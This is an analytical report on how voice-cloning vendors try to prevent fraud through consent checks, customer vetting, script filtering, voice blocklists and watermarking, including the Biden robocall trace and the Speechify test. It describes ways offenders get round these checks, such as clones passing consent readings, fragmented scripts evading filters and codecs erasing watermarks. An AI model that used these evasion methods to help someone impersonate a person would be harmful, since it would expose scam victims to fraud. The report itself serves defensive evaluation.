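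The developers tested the threshold on 13 consenting speakers. They report that it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of pairs of different speakers. In a live trial, another person's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

The two error rates come from very different amounts of data. The developers had 2,460 pairs of different speakers, so an error rate of 0.45% is about 11 pairs. They had only 84 pairs from the same speaker. One false reject among 84 would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% cannot be a simple count and presumably comes from a curve fitted to the scores. Thirteen people also cannot represent the accents, ages and microphones of a vendor's customers. The figures suggest that the check can tell ordinary people apart, but the true rate of false rejects could be several times higher than 0.5%.

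Alania-2 applies this check only to professional clones. For an instant clone, the customer's own statement is the only safeguard, as Saygili and colleagues acknowledge. ElevenLabs made a similar distinction in 2024. A spokesperson told Proof News that its "voice CAPTCHA" applied to the $99-a-month professional version, whereas the reporters had tested the $5 plan. PatientDesk AI makes the distinction because a professional clone reproduces a voice more closely. In its tests, professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the real speaker and instant clones about 0.65, but a telephone scam does not need the extra likeness. The company plans to add live verification for instant clones.

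### Replayed and synthetic readings

The error rates for Alania-2 apply to impostors who read the sentence in their own voice. A more serious offender would use the victim's voice, which speaker verification is badly suited to detect.

A replayed recording of the victim matches because the voice is the victim's. Asking the speaker to read a new phrase prevents this fairly well, since an earlier recording is unlikely to contain the whole sentence. A clone is harder to stop because it can say any sentence in a matching voice. Saygili and colleagues report an average similarity score of 0.56 for instant clones made from five seconds of audio, and higher scores with longer samples. If the consent check uses the same kind of embedding, a typical clone would score comfortably above the threshold of 0.45. Raising the threshold enough to exclude clones would probably exclude many genuine speakers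 too.

PatientDesk AI's service refuses to generate any sentence that is currently in use as a consent challenge, so nobody can pass the check with an instant clone from the same company. This does not block clones made with other services, and the developers do not report testing the check against them. Hugging Face acknowledges the same weakness in its own consent gate.

Speaker verification catches some clones by accident. Kato found that 32% of one voice-conversion system's clones of enrolled actors scored below a threshold set on real speech, which left about two-thirds above it. Synthetic audio seems to shift the speaker embedding slightly, even when a listener would still recognise the speaker, but a vendor cannot count on this shift persisting as cloning improves.

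A vendor therefore needs a separate check, often called anti-spoofing, that looks for signs of a loudspeaker or a speech generator instead of comparing voices. A genuine reading has to pass both checks. Kato notes that anti-spoofing detectors often fail on synthesis methods missing from their training data. Vendors can help by sharing their output. ElevenLabs gave the detection company Reality Defender more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of its training data, Biometric Update reports. This makes ElevenLabs clones easier to recognise but helps less with a model that someone has modified at home.

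Hosted vendors could also cooperate to stop people from using one vendor's service to fake the consent recording another requires. If they all used recognisable wording in their consent sentences, such as "I give my consent to use my voice", each could refuse to generate it for anyone. Hugging Face's sentences would suit this. Alania-2's are random, so vendors would have to share lists of the sentences currently in use. Either arrangement would remove the easiest source of fake recordings, but people could still make them with downloaded models.

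### Errors at scale

Even an accurate check can reject more honest customers than dishonest ones when few customers are dishonest. Suppose a hypothetical vendor receives 100,000 clone requests, 500 of which lack the speaker's consent. If its check stops 90% of those 500 and wrongly rejects 3% of the honest requests, it will reject 450 requests that lack consent and 2,985 honest ones.

| | Approved | Rejected |
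| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker consented | 96,515 | 2,985 |
| Speaker did not consent | 50 | 450 |

The check cuts the number of clones made without consent from 500 to 50. It also blocks 2,985 legitimate requests, so a vendor that treated every failure as attempted fraud would be wrong in about 87% of cases.

Allowing a second attempt would help both honest and dishonest customers. If each attempt were independent, only about 90 honest requests would fail twice, but another 45 dishonest requests would get through, nearly doubling the number of clones made without consent. Assuming independence also overstates the benefit to honest customers, because someone whose accent or hoarse voice caused the first failure will probably fail again for the same reason, whereas someone faking a reading can change the recording between attempts.

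Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Most honest customers lose a few minutes, and some give up and go to another vendor. A clone used in a family-emergency scam can cost one household thousands of dollars. Annoying 2,985 customers is justified if even a modest share of the 450 blocked requests would have led to fraud that the offender could not carry out with another tool. The case is much weaker if the check stops only 20% of offenders, because the vendor annoys the same number of honest people and prevents 100 clones instead of 450.

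Alania-2's reported error rates would give a much better result here. About two clones made without consent would get through, and roughly 500 honest requests would be blocked. But that holds only if all 500 offenders read the sentence in their own voices.

### Signed releases and human review

Respeecher, which sells to film and game producers, avoids much of this by having people control the cloning process. When Proof News looked at the company in 2024, customers could not make a clone without its involvement. They filled in a form saying whose voice they wanted and why. Respeecher then required an agreement signed by both parties and further security checks, and warned that the work might be costly.

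A signed release can specify terms that a spoken sentence leaves vague, such as how long the customer may use the clone and in which productions. It also identifies someone the speaker can sue. It doesn't prove that the speaker signed it, so the reviewer has to confirm that separately, for instance by contacting the speaker or their agent at an address found independently of the customer.

Listening to the recordings is a poor substitute. Kato describes an experiment in which 798 regular viewers of a Japanese online performer judged whether pairs of acted voices came from the same person. When neither voice was familiar, they did worse than chance. Even when one voice was the performer's, 56% said that a pair from two different people came from the same person, although software easily told the two apart. The study is preliminary because it used one performer and a single trial per condition,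 but it gives no reason to trust a reviewer's ear over a document and a telephone call.

Human review is also slow. At 15 minutes per request, the 100,000 requests in the example would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for a year. A company with a few hundred studio clients can afford human review, but a vendor selling $5 subscriptions can't afford it for every request. Reviewing only the 3,435 rejected requests would take about 860 hours, or about half a working year for one person. A mass-market vendor could therefore let software approve the easy cases and offer human review as an appeal, although 450 of the people entitled to appeal would be dishonest.

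### Consent with limits

All of these checks treat consent as something a person gives once, when the vendor creates the clone. In practice, people consent to particular uses and may change their minds.

A speaker can give real consent that covers far more uses than they intended. A narrator might agree to a clone so that a publisher can correct mistakes in one audiobook, and later hear it in an advertisement. The consent sentences in Hugging Face's demonstration name the model but not the project, and once the speaker has read them, the user can generate speech from any text. A vendor could also have the speaker state the purpose, but someone would then have to check later scripts against it. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told Proof News that his members want "informed consent" before a service accepts their voices, instead of a chance to opt out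 after they discover a clone.

When a speaker withdraws consent, the vendor can disable a hosted clone, but it cannot recall audio files that the customer has already downloaded. PatientDesk AI deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, according to Saygili and colleagues, but its professional clone still works without them. The clone is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the company trains for one voice, and the speaker needs the company to delete it.

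The speaker must also be able to reach the vendor. The account belongs to the customer, who might be a former employer or an ex-partner. A vendor that kept the speaker's verified contact details could tell them when a customer creates a clone and let them switch it off. LOVO's optional form could have been a start. Without this contact, the speaker has to send a takedown notice, and Proof News points out that an ordinary person may not know which service made the clone. Vendors could also make clones expire unless the speaker renews consent. This is technically simple. PlayHT limited its free version partly by deleting each clone after an hour.

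Some speakers cannot read a sentence aloud. A dead actor's family may have legal authority to license the voice, but no live check can confirm that authority. A patient who has lost their speech can still consent by typing, signing or appearing on video. Someone with a voice disorder may fail the check even if they can speak, because speech recognition software may transcribe their words incorrectly or their present voice may no longer match old recordings of the voice they want to restore.

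People who expect to lose their voice could record a consent statement while they still can, but the vendor would then have to accept an old recording, which a fresh-phrase check is meant to prevent. Document review, perhaps with confirmation from a clinician, suits these cases better. Scammers could pretend that their victim cannot speak, so the exception needs careful scrutiny. If this takes a few days, the delay hinders a scammer more than it does most patients, provided that the patient applies early enough.

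### A test of the strongest checks

The published tests show that particular checks can fail, but not how often. Consumer Reports used one employee's voice. Proof News reported whether a tool let its reporters through, not how many attempts succeeded. PatientDesk AI's figures cover different people reading in their own voices. None of them measured how often a current clone passes a fresh-phrase check that has both speaker verification and anti-spoofing.

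An independent laboratory could measure this with the vendors' cooperation and several hundred volunteers who agree to let it clone their voices. For each volunteer, testers would submit a genuine reading, a reading by another person, a replayed recording and readings generated by several cloning systems. Some systems should be newer than the latest update to the vendor's detector, because detectors tend to fail on unfamiliar methods. The testers would use ordinary phones and laptops, and record the results after one attempt and after several.

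A trial with few volunteers can make a weak check look strong. If none of *n* independent fake readings succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. If all 13 fake readings in a trial failed, the true success rate could still be about 20%. Testers would need around 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and they would have to repeat the test for each important cloning system.

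The laboratory should examine honest readings as closely as synthetic ones and report false rejects by language, accent, age and voice disorder, because an average of 3% could hide a group in which a third of people fail. It should also repeat the test every few months with new cloning systems. If only a few percent of synthetic readings pass and most honest people get through quickly, vendors could hardly justify relying on a ticked box for instant clones. If half of the synthetic readings pass, the check would still stop careless offenders, but the consumer groups could no longer call it reliable proof of consent.

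## Does vetting customers and restricting uses stop or trace misuse?

Unlike consent checks, customer vetting and use restrictions apply to the customer. They could stop misuse or help to trace it afterwards. Stopping it is much harder, because the vendor has to recognise a dishonest customer before the audio leaves its servers. Once somebody else has noticed the fraud, the vendor needs only a record that leads to a real person.

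### From an email address to an identity document

The lightest form of vetting is asking for an email address. Speechify required nothing more when the Consumer Federation of America tested it in July 2026, and most of the vendors in the Consumer Reports study did little to learn who their customers were. Providing an email address takes an honest customer a few seconds, but it leaves an investigator with a name that the customer may have invented and perhaps an internet address from the vendor's logs.

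A stricter check is to require a payment card. ElevenLabs took this step in early 2023, after users of the forum 4chan shared clips that imitated Emma Watson, Joe Rogan and other celebrities. The company announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). By January 2024, it required anyone cloning a voice to pay by credit card, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (2024).

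The $5 fee may deter a prankster but not someone who hopes to collect $5,400 from a frightened mother. The card is more useful because it links the user to a bank that has already identified them. But requiring a card excludes people who don't have one, and it removes anonymity from people with a good reason to want it, such as someone disguising their voice from a stalker.

An identity document gives the vendor much better evidence of the customer's name. Typically the customer photographs a passport or driving licence and then their own face, and software compares the two. This excludes people without current identity documents. The voice cloning company may also end up holding records of a customer's voice, face and passport together, which is most of what an impostor would want to steal.

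Vendors can also ask customers what they want the clone for. Customers can lie, but the vendor can compare their answers with their later behaviour. If a customer who registered to narrate audiobooks generates a dozen 20-second pleas for bail money, a reviewer has a reason to investigate. The question is a small burden on honest customers, though a game studio may not want to describe a title it hasn't announced.

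ElevenLabs says it vets customers at sign-up, but its safety page doesn't explain how. It is stricter with government bodies. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, they need written approval before they use the service, and the approval covers only the uses ElevenLabs specifies.

### Approving each customer

Microsoft applies that kind of approval to everyone who wants a custom voice. Under its Limited Access scheme, it accepts only "managed" customers, meaning organisations that already work with one of its account teams. Applicants choose a use case from a list and may not use the voice for anything else. Microsoft rejects forms that give a personal email address. It aims to reply within five to ten business days.

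The scheme also covers Microsoft's newest speech model, which clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio, but only for approved customers who upload a recorded consent statement (*MAI-Voice-2 Model Card*, 2026). The model costs $22 per million characters, so a 30-second script of about 450 characters would cost about one cent. That price wouldn't deter a scammer, so nearly all of the protection comes from the approval and the consent statement. Microsoft claims in *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible," but a recorded statement can't guarantee this because another tool can fake one.

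Screening can delay honest applicants or shut them out. In *Custom Avatar*, Amrutha M (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum why nobody had answered an application for a custom avatar, an animated speaking figure under the same scheme. A moderator replied that approval typically took one to two weeks and sometimes longer. Seventeen days later, a second moderator explained that the feature was open only to managed customers. Microsoft states in its general guidance that it cannot take requests to become one.

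An individual can still get a clone through somebody else's app. Microsoft's personal voice product lets approved businesses offer their own users a way to clone their own voices. A hospital or charity could offer it to patients who expect to lose their speech. The business then does much of the vetting, under conditions in Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*. The business must give each user an account, have them read a script that changes every time, and refuse existing recordings. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude patients whose only recordings are old home videos.

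OpenAI has loosened its approach since 2024 but still does not offer cloning to everyone. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a system that needed 15 seconds of speech to clone a voice, which the company had shown to "a small set of trusted partners". The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

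OpenAI now sells custom voices only to "eligible customers", who have to go through its sales team. It says it limits access to keep use safe. According to its documentation, OpenAI asks for a recording of a set consent phrase and a sample in the same voice, and caps each organisation at 20 voices made from recordings. Customers also give up some privacy, because they cannot create a voice under the arrangement in which OpenAI keeps none of their data.

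Approval of this kind very probably keeps out an opportunist with $5 and a clip from Instagram, but it is less clear that it selects for honest customers. A sales team has reasons unrelated to honesty to prefer a large company to a freelance narrator, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it rejects or why.

Both companies also offer synthetic voices that are easier to get than cloned ones. Microsoft says any Azure subscriber can use one of its standard voices without applying, and any customer of OpenAI's programming interface can create a voice from a written description. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, but a caller who pretends to be from the tax office needs only the voice of a calm, official-sounding adult. OpenAI's own sample description is of a calm, reassuring voice for customer support.

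### When the vetted customer is not the user

All of these checks identify whoever opened the account, who may not be the person using it.

If a scammer pays with a stolen card, the real owner may not notice the charge for weeks, while a family-emergency scam is over in an afternoon. A later dispute still warns the vendor that the account was probably fraudulent, and the vendor can then look at what the account produced.

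Scammers can use stolen passport scans to pass a weak document check. A stronger check that requires a live photograph makes them more likely to pay someone to pass it and hand over the password. They can also break into an honest customer's account. The more thoroughly a vendor vets its customers, the more such an account is worth to scammers, particularly if it watches approved customers less closely.

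Vendors can reduce the problem by rechecking customers later. Microsoft reserves the right to have customers reverify their information, and any vendor could ask for a new check when an account is suddenly used from a different country or device. OpenAI's cap of 20 voices limits what a thief could do with a hijacked account, although impersonating a chief executive takes only one.

Vetting works against organised fraud mainly by making offenders pay for a stolen or rented account. That could make thousands of cheap, low-yield calls unprofitable, but it would hardly affect an attempt to steal $25 million from an engineering firm. No vendor appears to have published how often it finds stolen or resold accounts, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

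### Rules on use and blocked voices

A prohibited-use policy limits what approved customers may do. Microsoft's code of conduct is unusually strict. Customers may not simulate the voice of a politician or government official even if that person agrees, make unsolicited calls, or claim to represent a company or public body without its permission. They must also tell listeners that the voice is synthetic.

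Written rules do little to stop someone who already intends to commit a crime. Their main use is to let the vendor act before anyone is harmed. ElevenLabs treats an attempt to break its policy as a violation, so it can ban a customer after one failed attempt to clone a senator's voice. Customers can appeal. The company may pass information to the authorities when the law requires it or when it believes this is necessary to prevent a serious risk of harm.

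The policy also applies to offline and on-premises use that ElevenLabs has agreed to in writing. In those cases the policy may be the only safeguard, because a vendor can't screen scripts that never reach its servers.

Blocked-voice lists turn one of these rules into software. A vendor can compute the speaker embedding of each uploaded sample and compare it with the embedding of everyone on the list. Each comparison carries a small risk of a false match, and the risks add up. If a fraction *f* of comparisons between different people produces a match, and the list holds *N* voices, the chance that an innocent customer's voice matches at least one of them is about

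1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With a false match rate of 0.1% and 1,000 listed voices, that chance is 63%. Reducing it to 1% requires a false match rate of about one in 100,000. With a threshold that strict, the vendor will miss more recordings of listed people when the audio is noisy or slightly altered. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true, but it explains why a list of a few hundred famous people is workable and a list of everyone who asks to be on it is much harder.

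The vendor also has to decide whom to list and which exceptions to allow. Murphy and colleagues report that in January 2024 ElevenLabs permitted clones of public figures, including politicians, if listeners could tell that the clip was a parody. Software that compares voices cannot distinguish satire from forgery. The company now says it blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, a rule that is easier to enforce but restricts satirists more.

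### Screening scripts when fraud is rare

A filter on the text could in principle catch fraud in any voice, cloned or ready-made. But as with consent checks, nearly all customers are honest, so even a good filter produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose customers generate 10 million clips, of which 1,000 are for fraud. A filter detects 90% of the fraudulent clips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 fraudulent clips and 99,990 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged clips are fraudulent. The filter is still useful, because a flagged clip is about 89 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But if the vendor blocked every flagged clip, it would block almost 100,000 honest requests. Many would come from customers whose work concerns fraud, such as crime dramatists or banks that record warnings for their account holders.

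Human reviewers could check the 100,890 flagged clips, but at two minutes each, this would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly two people working full-time for a year. Real volumes can be much larger. ElevenLabs said in January 2024 that it had generated more than 100 years of audio in 12 months. If the average clip lasted 20 seconds, that is about 158 million clips. A 1% false alarm rate would then flag about 1.6 million legitimate clips, enough to occupy about 30 full-time reviewers for a year. The company had 40 employees at the time, five of whom handled content moderation.

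Reviewing accounts instead of single clips makes the job manageable. Suppose the 10 million clips come from 500,000 accounts that make 20 clips each, and 50 of these accounts belong to scammers who make only scam audio. The vendor reviews an account only after its third flag. If false alarms occur at random, about 500 honest accounts will reach three flags, as will nearly all 50 scam accounts. Reviewers then have about 550 accounts to examine, of which one in eleven belongs to a scammer.

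This is an idealised case. False alarms aren't random, and a crime novelist will set off the filter repeatedly. By the third flag, two scam clips have already gone out, and some scams need only one. An offender can also spread the work over many accounts so that none reaches the limit. Vetting helps here even if it never identifies anyone, because an offender who needs a new card or passport for each account can't open hundreds of them. Reviewers can also use other signals. An hour-old account with a card from one country and a connection from another deserves more suspicion than a publisher's five-year-old account.

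Scammers can also evade a filter by rewording the script, or by generating it in harmless fragments and joining them. In the call to Deborah Del Mastro, a man made the threats and the supposed daughter only cried for help. If a vendor's software produced that cry, the text entered may have been a few words that didn't mention money, prison or a cartel.

### The Speechify test of July 2026

The Consumer Federation of America looked for these controls at Speechify and found almost none. Its testers opened free and paid accounts using only an email address. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed theirs. Speechify gave them a set script to read aloud but did not check that they read it, so they played a recording of something else.

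They then typed in scripts from known scams. One told the listener to pay $1.45 to release a parcel. In another, a boss stuck in a confidential meeting asked for five $100 gift cards. In the third, a tax official threatened criminal charges, and in the fourth, a grandchild under arrest begged for $5,000 in bail. Speechify's voices read all of them aloud without a warning or a block. For the last test, the group cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

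Speechify had customers tick a box confirming they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or politician. The company had itself advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the product as "Mr. President". The Federation found no sign that Obama had agreed.

Payment was a weak barrier too. Speechify included cloning in its Studio plans, which started at $19 a month, but a voice cloned in Studio also worked in the free version of its ordinary reading product.

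The testers wanted to show that safeguards were missing, and they did not run the same scripts through a competitor. An outside test also cannot rule out silent monitoring, in which software allows a clip but flags the account for review. That seems unlikely at Speechify, which states in its privacy policy that employees do not monitor user content and in its terms that it does not systematically review user material. The company does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint.

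Of the four scripts, the parcel and tax calls would work in any ready-made voice, and so would a romance scam. In a letter to ElevenLabs that the Joint Economic Committee published, Hassan noted that the company offers "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices". A vendor can deal with these frauds only by vetting customers, screening scripts and monitoring accounts, and Speechify's testers found little sign of any of these.

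### Tracing the Biden robocall

The best-documented attempt to trace a voice clone to its source concerns a call that thousands of voters received two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. In the call, a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. ElevenLabs already required payment by credit card for cloning, but this did not prevent the clone.

Nobody knew at first which company's software had produced the recording. Bloomberg News obtained a copy from the state attorney general's office and ran it through ElevenLabs' detection tool, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The recording had passed through the telephone network, and a moderator in the company's support forum said the tool worked properly only on original files.

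According to Murphy and colleagues, researchers at Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed noise and silence from the recording and cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces. The researchers compared these with samples from more than 100 speech generators and concluded that the audio almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned version through ElevenLabs' tool, the result rose from 2% to 84%.

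ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings within days. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account. The company declined to discuss the case, and it was not clear whether ElevenLabs gave the customer's card details to the New Hampshire authorities.

The account holder was probably not the person behind the faked Biden robocalls. Connecticut Public's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording. The magician told NBC News in February 2024 that a Democratic operative had paid him for it. So even a perfect customer record may have led only to the magician, and investigators needed his statement or other evidence to identify the client.

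In May 2024 the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2024), proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, which it imposed that September. The apparent violation was "spoofing", the use of a false caller ID, which someone using a human impressionist instead of a cloned voice could also have committed. A jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

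The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer and three companies, Lingo Telecom, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, over the making and distribution of the calls. ElevenLabs was not a defendant. The three companies settled, according to the federal court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Kramer never appeared in the case, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he told reporters that he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

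Tracing therefore worked in a narrow sense, because within a week outside experts named the tool and the vendor found the account. But the calls had already gone out, and the account holder lost little more than a subscription when suspended. Nearly two years later, the man who commissioned the recording had not paid the regulator or the voters.

The circumstances also favoured the investigators. The target was a sitting president, so the fraud was obvious at once. Recordings existed, and Pindrop, a specialist company, chose to analyse them. The clone came from a leading vendor whose output Pindrop could recognise. A family-emergency call usually leaves no recording. The victim can describe the voice, but no laboratory can identify the software from a description, so the police do not know which vendor's customer records to request.

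### The figures that vendors have not published

In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and Veed, asking for numbers as well as descriptions. In her letter to ElevenLabs, she asked how many users it had banned, how many clones had been made without consent, how many people had tried to clone a "no-go" voice, how many had succeeded, and what percentage of attempts the company believes it catches in real time. She also asked how often ElevenLabs tests and updates its list of terms prohibited in scripts.

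Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* quotes ElevenLabs as saying it has "a comprehensive set of safeguards", but the examples the company gave were already on its safety page. The other three companies did not immediately respond to Axios, which notes that nobody has accused the four of wrongdoing. None of them appears to have published answers to the senator's questions since.

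In January 2024, ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that "ninety-nine percent of use cases" were positive, which is the closest thing to a published misuse rate. If the other 1% of use cases also made up 1% of the audio, they would amount to a year of continuous speech.

A total number of bans would not settle much, because 10,000 bans could mean vigilant staff or a service overrun with criminals. These figures would tell far more:

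1. The number of accounts opened at each level of vetting, and how many of them the vendor later linked to fraud. The most informative comparison would be between the months before and after a vendor introduced a stricter check.

2. The share of applicants who gave up or failed at each check, and how many of those who appealed turned out to be honest.

3. The number of clips that the script filter flagged, how many of these reviewers confirmed as fraud, and how many known scam clips it had missed.

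4. The number of attempts to clone a listed voice, the share stopped before a clone existed, and the number of innocent customers whose voices matched by mistake.

5. How many clips a banned customer had typically made before the ban, and how many banned customers returned under another name.

6. The number of cases in which police asked for a customer's identity, how often the vendor could supply a name, and how often the name belonged to the offender.

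The misses in the third item are the hardest to count. In the earlier example, the filter misses 100 fraudulent clips among the roughly 9.9 million it passes. An auditor who listened to 10,000 of those at random would probably find none, since the expected number is 0.1. Two more practical methods are to check whether the filter flagged scams that banks or police had already traced to the vendor, or to submit known scam scripts from ordinary accounts, as the Consumer Federation did.

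Someone outside the companies would also have to define confirmed fraud. If each company used its own definition, one that investigated every complaint would look worse than one that investigated none, because it would report more fraud.

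## Can watermarks tie a recording to the service that made it?

Police who have a recording of a scam call need to know which vendor's customer records to request. If vendors put a recognisable watermark in everything they generated, police could trace the recording to the vendor and perhaps to the customer's account. The same watermark could help video platforms label synthetic speech, or trigger a warning on a phone during a call. The newest watermarks survive much more processing than those of 2024, but researchers have tested them mainly in simulations that only partly resemble real telephone calls.

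### Four ways to recognise a vendor's audio

A watermark is part of the sound itself, while provenance metadata is stored alongside the sound in the file. Under the C2PA standard, the vendor records how it made the file and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) explain that the signature matches only one exact version of the file, so ordinary compression or conversion breaks it. A phone call carries only sound, so the metadata never reaches the person who answers. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. C2PA is better suited to a publisher who wants to show where an audiobook came from than to someone tracing a scam.

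A vendor can also train a classifier to recognise its own output. The classifier learns from examples to detect small regularities that speech generators leave in the sound, so it works even on clips without a watermark. Serra and colleagues warn that common edits can weaken these regularities and that new models leave different ones. ElevenLabs' public classifier missed the Biden robocall until outside experts had cleaned up the telephone recording.

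A vendor can also search its own records. For every clip it generates, it can store a fingerprint, a compact summary of the sound that still matches after moderate noise or compression, and then check suspect recordings against the stored fingerprints. Serra and colleagues doubt that this could cover all synthetic audio, which they expect to reach hundreds of billions of clips, but they note that music services can identify a song among as many as a billion. One vendor's output is much smaller, perhaps 158 million short clips in 2023 for ElevenLabs. A vendor that kept its customers' scripts could also search them for the words in the recording.

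Stored records reduce customers' privacy. A patient who speaks through a voice clone all day would leave the vendor with a record of private conversations. Even if the vendor stored only fingerprints, it could confirm that the patient had said a particular thing.

### How a neural watermark works

Older watermarks follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as adding a faint echo. In a neural watermark, two networks learn the rules together. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a neural watermark called AudioSeal on 4,500 hours of speech (San Roman, Fernandez et al., *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, 2024). Most later papers use AudioSeal for comparison.

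The embedder takes a second of speech *s* and produces a faint signal *δ* of the same length. Adding them gives the marked audio:

*s*ₘ = *s* + *δ*

The training program then damages *s*ₘ by replacing some stretches with silence or unmarked speech and applying an edit such as noise, an echo or a change of speed. The detector receives the damaged audio and estimates the probability that the mark is present in each of the 16,000 samples per second. After each round, the program adjusts both networks to make the detector more accurate and *δ* harder to hear, penalising *δ* most where the speech is too quiet to cover it. Over many rounds, the detector learns to find the mark after these edits, and the embedder learns to put the mark where they do it little harm.

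Listeners gave the watermarked speech an average quality score of 77, compared with 80.5 for the originals. Because the detector produces a result for each audio sample, it can also show where synthetic words inserted into a genuine recording begin and end.

In tests on 10,000 clips, AudioSeal detected an average of 98% of the marked clips across 15 conditions and wrongly flagged 4% of the unmarked ones. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy in real use, because the researchers chose the best detection threshold separately for each edit, which isn't possible when the edits to a clip are unknown. After a filter had removed the low frequencies, AudioSeal wrongly flagged 60% of the unmarked clips.

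AudioSeal marks finished audio, so a vendor can add it to any speech generator. But marking is a separate step, and anyone running an open-weight model can skip it. Other methods build the mark into generation. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) presents one called Redwing, for models that generate speech as a string of audio codes. A secret key determines whether the model is slightly more or slightly less likely to choose certain codes at each moment. The detector turns the audio back into codes and checks whether they follow the key.

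This conversion is imperfect, and some codes come back as others that sound similar. The researchers counted these substitutions in 20 hours of speech and designed Redwing to treat likely substitutes almost alike, so a swap does little damage. The detection score should grow with the square root of the clip's length, so a clip four times as long should score about twice as high. A few seconds of a supposed daughter crying would therefore provide little evidence of a watermark.

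### Chance matches and account numbers

A watermark may only mark speech as synthetic, or it may carry a number that identifies a vendor or an account. A detector can find such a number in unmarked audio by chance. If it reads unmarked audio as random bits and looks for one particular 16-bit pattern, it will find a full match in one of every 65,536 (2¹⁶) clips on average.

Processing often flips a few bits, so a practical detector must tolerate errors. If it allows up to *k* wrong bits out of *n*, the chance of a false match is

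*P* = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits from *n*. For a 32-bit mark with up to four errors, this is 41,449 / 4,294,967,296, or about 10 in a million. The longer mark therefore tolerates some damage and still gives fewer false matches than a perfect 16-bit match. Real detectors may read some voices or kinds of noise in a consistent way, so their makers have to measure the false alarm rate as well as calculate it.

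The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many clips the detector examines. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day. A rate of one in a thousand would produce about a million wrong flags daily, while one in 100,000 would produce about 10,000. Many robustness tests allow a rate of 1%, which would produce 10 million wrong flags a day. A watermark that does well at 1% might do much worse at the stricter threshold a large platform needs.

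Account numbers make chance matches more likely, because a match to any valid number counts. Suppose a vendor gives each of a million accounts its own 32-bit number and accepts matches with up to four wrong bits. A clip the vendor never made would match about ten accounts on average. Requiring an exact match would reduce the chance of a false match to about one in 4,300, but then a single wrong bit would prevent the vendor from identifying the account.

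AudioSeal avoids part of this problem by detecting whether a mark is present before it reads the number, but it can still misread the number. With 10,000 possible sources and the usual edits, it traced 56% of clips to the right source. It traced 12% of the clips in which it found a mark to the wrong source, an error that could lead investigators to accuse an innocent customer. Its 16 bits also allow only 65,536 numbers, too few for a service with millions of users. A mark that identifies only the vendor may be safer, since the vendor can then find the account in its own records.

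### Marks that survive processing

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings, and each watermark failed in at least some settings. Some of the watermarks may still be useful, since some of those settings may be rare in practice, but the results undermine claims of general robustness based on a few tests that the inventors chose.

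Software that rebuilds speech, rather than just compressing it, did the most damage to watermarks. A neural codec reduces speech to a short code and generates it again from that code, and some noise removers also generate a clean version of the recording. Both aim to preserve only the voice and the words, so they can discard a faint watermark. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such conditions, and later researchers began to include them in training.

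*CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) did this for a mark that a vendor adds after generation. It compared the mark with five older methods on 2,620 clips, with every detector set to a 1% false alarm rate on clean audio. The table converts the scores into approximate detection rates, assuming equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips and a false alarm rate that stays at 1%.

| Processing | AudioSeal | Best older method | CRAW |
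| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction to telephone sampling rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Very strong MP3 compression | 76% | 80% | 100% |
| Removal of heavy noise | 2% | 46% | 90% |
| A common neural codec | 8% | 15% | 98% |
| The hardest neural codec tested | 1% | 4% | 71% |

As a tradeoff, CRAW has slightly lower sound quality than AudioSeal on a standard automatic measure. It also takes about 170 milliseconds to mark a clip, which is trivial for an audiobook but noticeable in live voice conversion.

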